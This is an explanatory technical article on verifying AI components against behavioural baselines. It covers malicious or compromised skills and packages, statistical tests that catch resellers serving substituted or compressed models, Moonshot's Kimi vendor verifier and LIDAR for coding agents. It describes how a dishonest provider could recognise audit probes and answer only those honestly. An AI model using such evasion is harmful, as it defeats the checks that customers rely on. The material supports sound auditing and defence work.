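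This certificate does not show that a skill is safe. Chettupalli and Dingari scanned the 87 benchmark skills and found that risk was unrelated to how much a skill helped. A weather skill that gives excellent forecasts but also passes every location to an advertiser could easily get a certificate. In principle, the same design could be used to count unwanted actions instead of correct answers, but it would need separate error limits and a way to observe those actions.

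#### An old log as a baseline

In one of the simulations, the registry compared new runs with the skill against a stored baseline of old runs without it, and the provider had improved the model in between. Every statistical rule failed, admitting useless skills in 65% to 99% of exams. Chettupalli and Dingari conclude that both kinds of run must take place at the same time.

A company that has a component's files can follow this advice by keeping an exact copy of the approved version. It can then run the old and new versions side by side, as Preflight does, so that a change in the model or the sandbox affects both. A log from the day of registration is a weaker substitute, but it still records what the component did when the company approved it.

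### When the first version was already malicious

Jandali and colleagues describe an earlier version as a reference, not as proof that a package is benign. A leak in the first recorded version becomes part of the baseline, so Δ stays empty for every later version with the same leak. Δ is also empty for a version that removes the leak, so the comparison would not reveal that the leak had ever existed.

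*CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and went undiscovered on Python's public registry from March 2021 until November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. Malicious skills also tend to have no clean earlier version. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) compared 44 malicious skills found in the wild with a collection of known ones and recognised only three as near-copies. Comparing versions is therefore a better defence against someone who takes over a trusted package, as happened to LiteLLM, than against someone who publishes a malicious one from the start.

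Even when a component's history is clean, someone has to choose which earlier releases to compare a new one with. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this choice in pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages and has an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence of who published it than an earlier release had. This evidence concerns publishing rather than behaviour, but a behavioural baseline requires the same choice. Only 17.5% of attacked packages had any such evidence from earlier releases. When pnpm compared a release with all earlier ones, it blocked a genuine security fix, semver 6.3.1, which caused 14 of the 16 failures among the 1,000 most popular packages. Comparing only within the same version line would let the fix through, but it would also let through a malicious release of axios, a widely used package for web requests.

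Behavioural baselines involve a similar trade-off. If a company compares each version only with the one before, the baseline can drift a long way through small changes that each looked acceptable. If it allows anything that some earlier version did, a dangerous function that the supplier removed years ago can return unnoticed.

The supplier is a poor choice to pick the baseline alone, since it may be dishonest or unaware that it has been attacked. Preflight's baseline for LiteLLM, version 1.82.6, had better support. After the March attack, LiteLLM's team compared that version with the public source code. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions. A publisher's signature alone would not have been enough. On 21 October, the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0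 (LiteLLM, 2026). A customer who first installed LiteLLM that morning could have recorded a malicious baseline from a correctly signed package.

Waiting before registration would help against attacks of this sort. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases and found that a strict delay of one day would have kept out 36 of them. The delay would not have kept out the package that stole credentials for more than three years. In such a case, the checker has to judge the first version by a scan, a review of the source code or a comparison that doesn't involve an earlier version. Preflight can do this for packages by using an empty baseline, but it also counts the legitimate connection to the forecast service. SkillSentry's comparison is more selective, because an agent can usually attempt a task without the skill, whereas a program often can't run without a package it depends on.

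## Testing a hosted model against a stored baseline

A company can't run the old and new versions of a hosted model side by side, as it can with a package or skill, because the supplier keeps the model and sends only text. If the company's agent uses a well-known language model through a reseller, the reseller could switch to a cheaper model, an older release or a heavily compressed copy without changing the name on the bill. The company has no model file to hash, and hashing the answers would not help because a genuine model can answer the same question differently each time.

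### Why identical weights give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

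where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the server picks the first one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases.

At a temperature of zero the server always takes the highest-scoring token, but its answers still vary somewhat. Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the scores. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can determine which one the server picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put one-word questions to 165 hosted models and repeated them at temperature zero. A single provider gave the same answer every time in 90.4% of cases.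 Pooling the answers from different providers of the same model lowered the share to 84.5%.

Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may add standing instructions, penalise repeated words or store the weights at lower precision, often without documenting it. A useful test has to distinguish a substituted model from a genuine one with different settings, and existing methods differ most on this point.

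### From enrolment to verdict

In most of these tests, the company first enrols the model by sending probes to a deployment it trusts, such as the developer's own service or a copy of published weights on its own machine. It repeats each probe and stores the answers as the baseline. Later it sends the same probes to the hosted model, with the same settings as far as possible, and calculates a distance between the new answers and the stored ones. It sets a threshold based on the distances that genuine deployments produce. If the hosted model's distance is below the threshold, the company accepts the supplier's claim, and if it is above, the company investigates. A test's power is the share of real differences it detects.

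In 2019, Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee proposed sensitive-sample fingerprinting, an early method that needs no statistics, for customers who upload their own neural network to a cloud service. Before the upload, the customer uses the weights to compute inputs whose outputs change as much as possible when any weight changes. The customer later sends these inputs to the cloud and checks that the outputs still match. This works well if the customer has the weights and the network always gives the same output for the same input. Someone who buys access to a commercial language model usually has neither the weights nor repeatable outputs.

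### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for language models. The customer collects one sample of answers from a reference deployment P and another from the hosted model Q, then tests whether both could come from the same distribution. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of answers within each sample with the similarity between samples:

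MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the hosted model, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues tried several measures, and the best one counted the positions at which both answers had the same token.

Suppose the probe is a coin flip, and the reference model answers "heads" 70% of the time and the hosted model 40%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two hosted answers agree with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and a hosted answer agree with probability 0.46. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If both models answered "heads" 70% of the time, the MMD would be zero.

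Samples differ slightly even when the models are identical, so the customer has to know how large a distance chance could produce. A permutation test estimates this by pooling all the answers, then repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups and recalculating the distance. If five of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is 0.005, and a test at the 1% level would reject the claim that the models are the same.

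In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (services offering a particular model) at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Providers commonly run these models at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from the published model at both. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Each audit cost less than $1.

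Some differences were large. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, but a different sampling setting could also cause that, so the result does not show that Perplexity had substituted another model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company learned of the work only on publication.

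*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less favourable results for the test. For smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The distance between two honest providers' deployments of the same model could also be large, because providers use different software to run it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a provider has not compressed the model, and a deployment may fail because of its software rather than compression.

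### Audits of resellers

More recent audits have examined resellers, which have a stronger motive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developers do not. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

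To check their tools, they set up six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served a different model from the one they claimed to serve. LLMmap raised false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions.

These error rates may not apply when the real model is missing from the library. LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2.2 and 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly have scored that high. LLMmap probably returned the nearest entry in the library, so the match is poor evidence that the endpoints were running GLM-4-9B, though they may still not have been running GPT-5.

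*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, while other models give different answers. During enrolment, KBF keeps only the questions that the reference model answers consistently under several settings. It then repeats those questions to measure how often the reference model's answers change.

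For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened on 1.3% of 224 questions. The measured rate could be below the true rate by chance, so KBF uses an upper confidence limit, about 4.4% here. It flags an endpoint if a model with that error rate would produce that many mismatches or more less than 5% of the time. Of six resellers' Sonnet endpoints, four passed with mismatch rates between 2.2% and 5.4%, and two failed with 13.4% and 43.8%. Across six models, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, and six of the seven were sold as Claude.

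Fang and colleagues also compared methods on honest endpoints with changed instructions, temperatures or background documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, and Model Equality Testing raised 29. Both caught all 60 substitutions. The comparison is a little unfair to Model Equality Testing, an older method that checks whether two distributions are equal. New instructions change the distribution, so the test should raise an alarm. But a customer who wants to detect a substituted model can't use a test that also reacts to changed instructions.

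### One Token Is Enough

Bruckner's method, published in July 2026, relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and Llama 3.3 tended to give 53.

He gave the models ten tasks: pick a random number from 1 to 10 and another from 1 to 100, flip a coin, name a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, and state a favourite number and a favourite colour. He set each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations, or probe cells. He put each question to each of the 165 models 30 times, or 15 times for the most expensive ones, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The whole survey collected 326,047 answers and cost $34.44.

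A model's fingerprint is the share of each answer in each cell. To compare a stored fingerprint P with a new one Q, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one cell, let M be the average of the two sets of shares. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum covers all the possible answers. The result is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the two models never give the same answer.

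Take the coin flip again, with shares of (0.7, 0.3) in the baseline and (0.4, 0.6) at the re-check. The average M is (0.55, 0.45), and the two sums are

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.068

0.4 log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.45) ≈ 0.065.

Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.067 bits, which in a single cell would be no reason for suspicion. When Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared them, the median divergence in a cell was 0.075, against 0.489 between different models. The final score averages all cells, which evens out much of the chance variation.

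#### Error rates

Bruckner measured accuracy by comparing halves of each model's data. Pairing the two halves from the same model gave 165 genuine comparisons, and pairing halves from different models gave 27,060 false ones. With all 40 cells, the equal error rate was 7.3%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models at the same rate as it accepts false ones.

| Probe cells used | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 40 |
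|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 23.3% | 13.2% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cells. A check that collects 15 one-word answers for each of 16 cells needs 240 answers in total and costs a few cents at most.

A customer should expect more errors than this. In each genuine comparison, the reference and the sample checked against it came from the same survey and the same mix of providers, whereas a customer would typically enrol a model at the developer's service and check it at a reseller. When Bruckner took the reference from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine comparison gives a smaller distance than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The false comparisons were also easier than many real cases, because they paired each model with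 all the others, whereas a dishonest reseller would probably substitute a close relative of the advertised model.

Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning changes how they arrive at their one-word replies. He didn't measure how far fingerprints drift over several months, so it is unclear how long a stored baseline remains useful.

#### Ten of 34 provider pairs

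OpenRouter sometimes sent requests for the same model to different providers, which gave Bruckner 34 pairs of providers to compare. The median distance between two providers' answers was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. In ten pairs, the distance was above the 5th percentile of distances between different models.

These ten pairs passed the 5th percentile, which means only that each pair's answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, for example, had a distance of 0.392, below the median for different models. The most extreme pair, Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, was well above that median at 0.716.

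The ten pairs are good evidence that models served under the same name can behave noticeably differently. A company that switches providers should therefore record a new baseline or at least check the old one. But the comparison does not show which provider departed from the original model, or why. One of them may have compressed the weights with the developer's permission, or installed a newer version. Some providers also supplied few answers, so their fingerprints are less reliable. For these reasons, 10 out of 34 is not an estimate of how many providers cheat. Comparing each provider with the developer's own service, or with published weights, would at least show which one had changed.

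#### How many alarms would be false

Substituted models, like malicious skills, may be rare enough that most alarms are false. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 endpoints an auditor checks serve a substituted model, and the test misses 7.3% of substitutions and flags 7.3% of genuine models. It would flag about 46 substituted models and 69 genuine ones, so about 60% of the alarms would be false.

| | Endpoints | Flagged |
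|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | 50 | about 46 |
| Genuine model | 950 | about 69 |

About 69 of the 115 alarms, or 60%, would be false. An alarm raises the probability of substitution from 5% to 40%, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

Repeating the test would help if its errors were independent. Only about five of the 69 genuine models would then fail a second time, along with about 43 of the substituted ones, so roughly one alarm in ten would be false. But many errors are not independent, since a genuine model with unusual standing instructions is likely to fail every time. The auditor would learn more from a different kind of test or from asking the provider about its settings.

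### DistDNA

Bruckner's test checks one claimed identity, while *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) tries to identify which of many known models is answering. It starts from the problem that, in its measurements, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's fingerprint about as far as switching to another model in the same family.

They therefore enrol each model under eight combinations of sampling settings. For each combination they collect four answers to each of 20 ordinary instructions, or 640 answers per model. A separate program, an encoder, turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. DistDNA then calculates the MMD with a different similarity measure from the one Gao and colleagues used:

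k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²),

where z and w are the vectors for two answers and σ sets the scale. The value is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, so two answers with similar meanings count as similar even if their words differ. To identify a hosted model, DistDNA collects 80 new answers and picks the enrolled model with the nearest fingerprint.

With 115 enrolled models, the method picked the right one 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier method. This is a gain of 7.6 percentage points; the 10.36% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative. Adding a trained classifier raised accuracy to 89.9%. In a separate trial with 86 live commercial services, accuracy was 86.8% without the classifier. In 63 of that trial's 68 errors, the method confused models from the same family, which are also the most likely substitutes.

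All these results assume that the true model is in the library. Hu and colleagues also tested models outside it. With a distance threshold set to accept 95% of known models, DistDNA accepted 83.5% of samples from unknown models as known. A trained filter reduced this to 52.2%. A stricter version reduced it to 18.3%, but also rejected 15.5% of samples from known models. DistDNA is therefore more useful for suggesting what a suspicious endpoint might be running than for deciding whether to trust it, and any suggestion will be wrong if the reseller uses a model outside the library.

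### Tests that use token probabilities

An answer shows which token the server drew, but not how likely the model considered it or the alternatives. Some providers also return the logarithms of these probabilities for the five to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and repeat this ten times. They then compare the average log probability of each token with its average in the baseline:

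S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.53 and another's from −1.20 to −1.26, S is 0.045. A permutation test then shows whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The sensitivity evaluation used 290 altered versions of five small open models, made by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. Many of the changes were tiny. The test achieved an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

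Most customers cannot use this method, because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method also detects changes of every kind, including new chips and software, so a customer would have to investigate each change to find out whether it mattered. When the team monitored 189 endpoints, they detected likely changes about twice a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and slightly less than once a year at Chutes. The test would also miss any substitution that the reseller made before the first check.

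#### Calculating the probabilities locally

A customer who has the advertised model's weights can calculate the probabilities without the provider's help. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this to catch resellers that divert only some requests to a cheaper model. They run each returned answer through their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

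sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance of the surprisal that the advertised model would produce at that position. A z of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers in the same direction. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's z values balance out at about zero. If another model wrote one answer in ten, some of those answers will still have unusually high z values. The method counts answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations normally produce. Mei and colleagues set this limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations. In one test, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

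The method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, served from the developer's own platform. With answers of ordinary length, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute received a quarter of the requests.

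*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) offers an alternative for customers who do not have the weights. It uses requests for random numbers and strings, much as Bruckner does, and estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts.

### Access, cost and accuracy

The figures in the last column come from different experiments and measure different things, so they do not rank the methods.

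| Method | What the customer needs | Cost of a check | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and answers from a trusted deployment | Under $1 | Median power of 77.4% at 5% false alarms |
| One Token Is Enough | Text, and answers from a trusted deployment | A few cents at most for 240 one-word answers | Equal error rate of 9.5%, or 7.3% with all 40 cells |
| KBF | Text, and answers from a trusted deployment | Up to $0.67 | Caught all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 trials |
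| DistDNA | Text, and 640 stored answers for each candidate model | 80 answers | Named the right model 81.3% of the time |
| API-TAIL | Text, the model's weights and a GPU | Up to $0.16 and 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 experiments with 10% substitution |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the provider | $0.14 for a year of hourly checks | AUC of 0.915 on small changes |

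A company whose provider returns log probabilities could also combine the methods, running the one-letter test every hour and a slower text-based test whenever the first detects a change. The second test would help to establish whether the model still matched the one the company had enrolled. Both tests depend on the provider treating probes like any other request. A dishonest provider that recognised the probes could send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's everyday questions are harder to single out than a repeated "x", and an auditor can reword them, although he has not yet tested whether a reworded question produces the same fingerprint.

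## Baseline checks for model providers and coding agents

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host copies and sell access to them. If the developer also runs its own service, that service can provide the behavioural baseline for every other host. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has tested hosts of its Kimi K2 models this way since 2025. It began with tool calls because customers had complained that K2's were unreliable at some hosts. A tool call is a structured message that a model outputs to make an agent's software run a function.

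### Replaying requests to other hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 fixed requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. Each request contains a conversation and a list of available tools. The testing toolkit EvalScope includes half of the requests, and its documentation page, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, shows an example in which a user chats about a wallpaper image and the model can search the web or open a page. Moonshot's service replied without doing either, so a host that searched the web at that point would depart from the baseline.

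The first measure is agreement on when to call a tool. It is an F1 score that treats Moonshot's decision as the correct one. Suppose a checker sends 100 requests and gets these results (the counts are invented):

| | Moonshot's service called a tool | Moonshot's service did not |
|---|---|---|
| Host called a tool | 36 | 9 |
| Host did not | 14 | 41 |

Then

precision = 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80

recall = 36 / (36 + 14) = 0.72

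F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) ≈ 0.76.

The score ignores which tool the host called. If Moonshot's service searched the web and the host opened a page, the two still agree.

The second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that are valid. Each tool comes with a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. If a forecast tool requires a field named "city", a call that supplies "town" is invalid. With 40 valid calls out of 45, the invented host would score 88.9%. A valid call can still be wrong, for example if it requests the forecast for Rome when the user mentioned Paris.

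Moonshot also replayed the requests to its own service several times to measure how much the agreement score varies by chance. For K2 Thinking, the average score was 76% and the lowest was 75.81%. So on a rerun, roughly one in four tool calls was made in response to a request that the stored baseline had answered without one. For K2 0905, the average was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepts hosts that score above 73% for K2 Thinking and above 80% for K2 0905.

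### Results from November 2025

Moonshot tested both models on 15 November 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Host | Tool calls | Agreement (F1) | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,958 | Baseline | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 1,703 | At least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 1,893 | At least 73% | 84.63% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.22% | 96.46% |
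| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 3,657 | 68.10% | 83.05% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot AI | 1,274 | Baseline | 100% |
| K2 0905 | DeepInfra | 1,365 | At least 80% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | NovitaAI | 1,299 | At least 80% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| K2 0905 | Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

A host can do well on tool-call validity and badly on tool-call timing, or the reverse. Every call that Groq's K2 0905 made was valid, but it often called tools at different points from Moonshot's service. Together's K2 0905 passed on timing, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. NovitaAI narrowly failed with one model and had a perfect validity score with the other on the same day, so a host's result for one model is a poor guide to its other models.

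The F1 score can also make a large fault look small. Chutes called a tool for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as often as Moonshot, and still came within five points of passing. A host that called a tool every time would have scored about 66%. The number of tool calls shows this fault more clearly than the F1 score does.

*DiFR* (2025) describes such figures as "coarse statistics" and proposes a finer comparison. The checker sends requests at temperature zero and replays them on a trusted copy of the model. Normally, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. A change is much less likely to go unnoticed this way, but the checker has to run the model. For Kimi K2 that can take at least 16 GPUs, according to the deployment guide that Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) cite in *Ventor-QTest*.

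### How vLLM lost most of its tool calls

vLLM is an open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Moonshot's test on K2 0905 with vLLM 0.11.0. The weights were the ones Moonshot had published, but the model produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. An outside auditor with only those numbers might well have suspected a cheaper model.

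The engineer found three faults, all in the software around the model. Two of them involved the chat template that formats the model's input.

The most damaging fault left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker if the serving program passes it an option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only options that a template declares, and Moonshot's template did not declare this one. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model often continued it as ordinary prose instead of calling a tool.

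Another fault occurred when an earlier message in a conversation was empty. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, which the template was not written to handle, so the template inserted the list's programming code into the conversation.

The last fault was in vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output. K2 labels its calls in a fixed format, such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes copied their format and wrote "search:2", and the parser failed and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old labels before the model reads them.

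Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 (971 in the article's text, but 1,007 in its table and in Moonshot's own results). Agreement reached 83.57%, which is within the range of Moonshot's reruns of its own service. Another 318 calls were still invalid. In some, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service has a component, the Enforcer, that restricts the model's output to the tools in the current request, but vLLM had no equivalent.

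A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, and part of the fault was in the template that Moonshot itself had distributed. The baseline also reflects the label rewriting and the Enforcer in Moonshot's service, so a host can run exactly the published weights and still fail. This probably explains why SGLang, a similar open-source program, and four commercial hosts all had validity scores between 71.96% and 73.13% for K2 0905, close to vLLM's 76%. Moonshot does not give the causes, but it advises hosts to add a constraint like the Enforcer.

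### Accident or dishonesty

Other evidence suggests that such faults are common. OpenRouter, the marketplace Bruckner used for his survey, has checked the validity of billions of tool calls. In *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), it reports that it found no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone and more often traced bad calls to parsers. *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI's account of hosting Kimi K2.5, likewise mentions mismatches between the public chat template and the software behind the developer's own service.

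Many of these faults disappear with time. Oliva writes that hosts differ most just after a model's release, and that fixing the software for Kimi K2 took weeks even though Moonshot had prepared vLLM and SGLang in advance. A customer who finds a mismatch in the first week should therefore report it and test again before accusing anyone.

Clark (2025) goes further in *Provider Variance*, saying OpenRouter does not believe any of its providers has ever deliberately reduced quality. OpenRouter has a financial interest in this view because it earns money by sending customers to those providers, but it also has unusually good data. The judgement may not apply to unofficial resellers like those Zhang and colleagues audited, whose customers have fewer ways to complain.

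Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that a service's responses alone cannot prove which part of the service changed or whether anyone intended the change. In their test, six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model all gave measurably different answers from DeepSeek's own service, but the size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. A mismatch may therefore be neither deliberate nor harmful.

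### The wider Kimi Vendor Verifier

In April 2026, Moonshot released a larger set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about K2 Thinking's benchmark scores involved incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 in its own service's thinking mode. It also fixed top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The verifier first checks whether other hosts enforce the official settings too.

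EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes this check. It sends 11 probes, each a request to say "OK" and nothing else. Ten of them test five settings (temperature, top-p, two penalties that discourage repetition, and the number of answers), each once with its official value and once with a different one. The host must accept the official value and reject the other with HTTP 400, the standard code for a bad request. The eleventh probe attaches no setting. EvalScope repeats all 11 for five configurations. Timeouts and server errors do not count as rejections, so a host cannot pass just by being unreliable.

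The check is easy to run and catches a common mistake, but it covers only which temperatures the host accepts. A host could reject every request for a wrong temperature and still run the model at a temperature other than the official one. A host that lets customers choose the temperature fails the check, even if it uses the official value for those who request it.

A host that passes goes on to the other tests:

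| Test | Faults it is meant to expose | Score of Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Broken image handling (a five-minute check) | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Faults that appear in long answers, including damage from quantization | 98.4 |
| K2 Vendor Verifier | Badly timed or invalid tool calls | Baseline for the F1 score |
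| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding tasks | Not listed |

Moonshot has not released its version of SWE-Bench, which needs a special sandbox. For the image and mathematics tests, the baseline is a total score instead of a stored response to each request, so a host could match it while getting different questions right. Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, far more work than Bruckner's 240 one-word answers. However, one-word answers would not reveal that a host mishandles images or tool calls.

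### The developer as examiner

Moonshot AI sells access to its models in competition with the hosts it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents new results and also promotes Moonshot's own service as giving a "major performance boost" for tool calls. Moonshot also chooses the requests, the baseline and the passing score. A host that sensibly answers a question without a web search loses points if Moonshot's service made one.

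Still, the main finding has some independent support. Clark reports that the frequency of tool calls also varied among Kimi K2 hosts in OpenRouter's customer traffic, where Moonshot had no control over the requests.

Publishing the tests helps keep Moonshot honest, since a host that disputes its score can rerun half of the requests. It also helps hosts repair their software, as the vLLM engineer did. Moonshot says it will also maintain a public ranking to encourage hosts to put accuracy first. OpenRouter prefers to show results to providers privately before publishing them. This gives providers time to fix an honest mistake, but their customers don't know about it in the meantime.

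Publishing the probes, however, makes it easier for a dishonest host to recognise them and answer only those properly. Moonshot has kept the other half of its 4,000 requests private, and a host that did much better on the public half would look suspicious. But Moonshot has to send the private requests to a host to test it, and the host can store them. Wu, Ying and colleagues conclude that a hidden set delays this kind of cheating but does not prevent it.

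A baseline that depends on the developer's service may also outlast it. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot plans to withdraw K2.6 and K2.7 Code from its API at the end of December 2026. Checkers could still use the stored responses or run the public weights themselves, but they could no longer send new probes to Moonshot's API.

### LIDAR: identifying the model in a coding agent

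A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands. It combines a model, often a remote one, with a framework (also called a harness) on the developer's computer. The framework gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The added instructions and tools alter the model's answers, which makes fingerprints based on plain questions less reliable. But the developer's computer can record every file the agent opens, every edit it makes and every test it runs.

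Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use this record to identify the model. Their method, LIDAR, sets the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

| Behaviour | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an edit | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The agent decides whether to test its work | The instructions require a test |
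| Recovering from a failure | Run the tests, then fix a function that recognises even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test run stops with a temporary error |
| Resolving a conflict | Make usernames lower-case without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires capital letters to stay |

Models approach even the easiest task differently. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before it finished, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

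One run of all six versions makes a sample. LIDAR condenses a sample into 272 numbers, of which 144 describe behaviour in particular versions, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs. At enrolment, LIDAR collects 15 samples from each known model. It then compares a new sample x with the stored samples of each model c:

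s_c(x) = log[(1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2t)],

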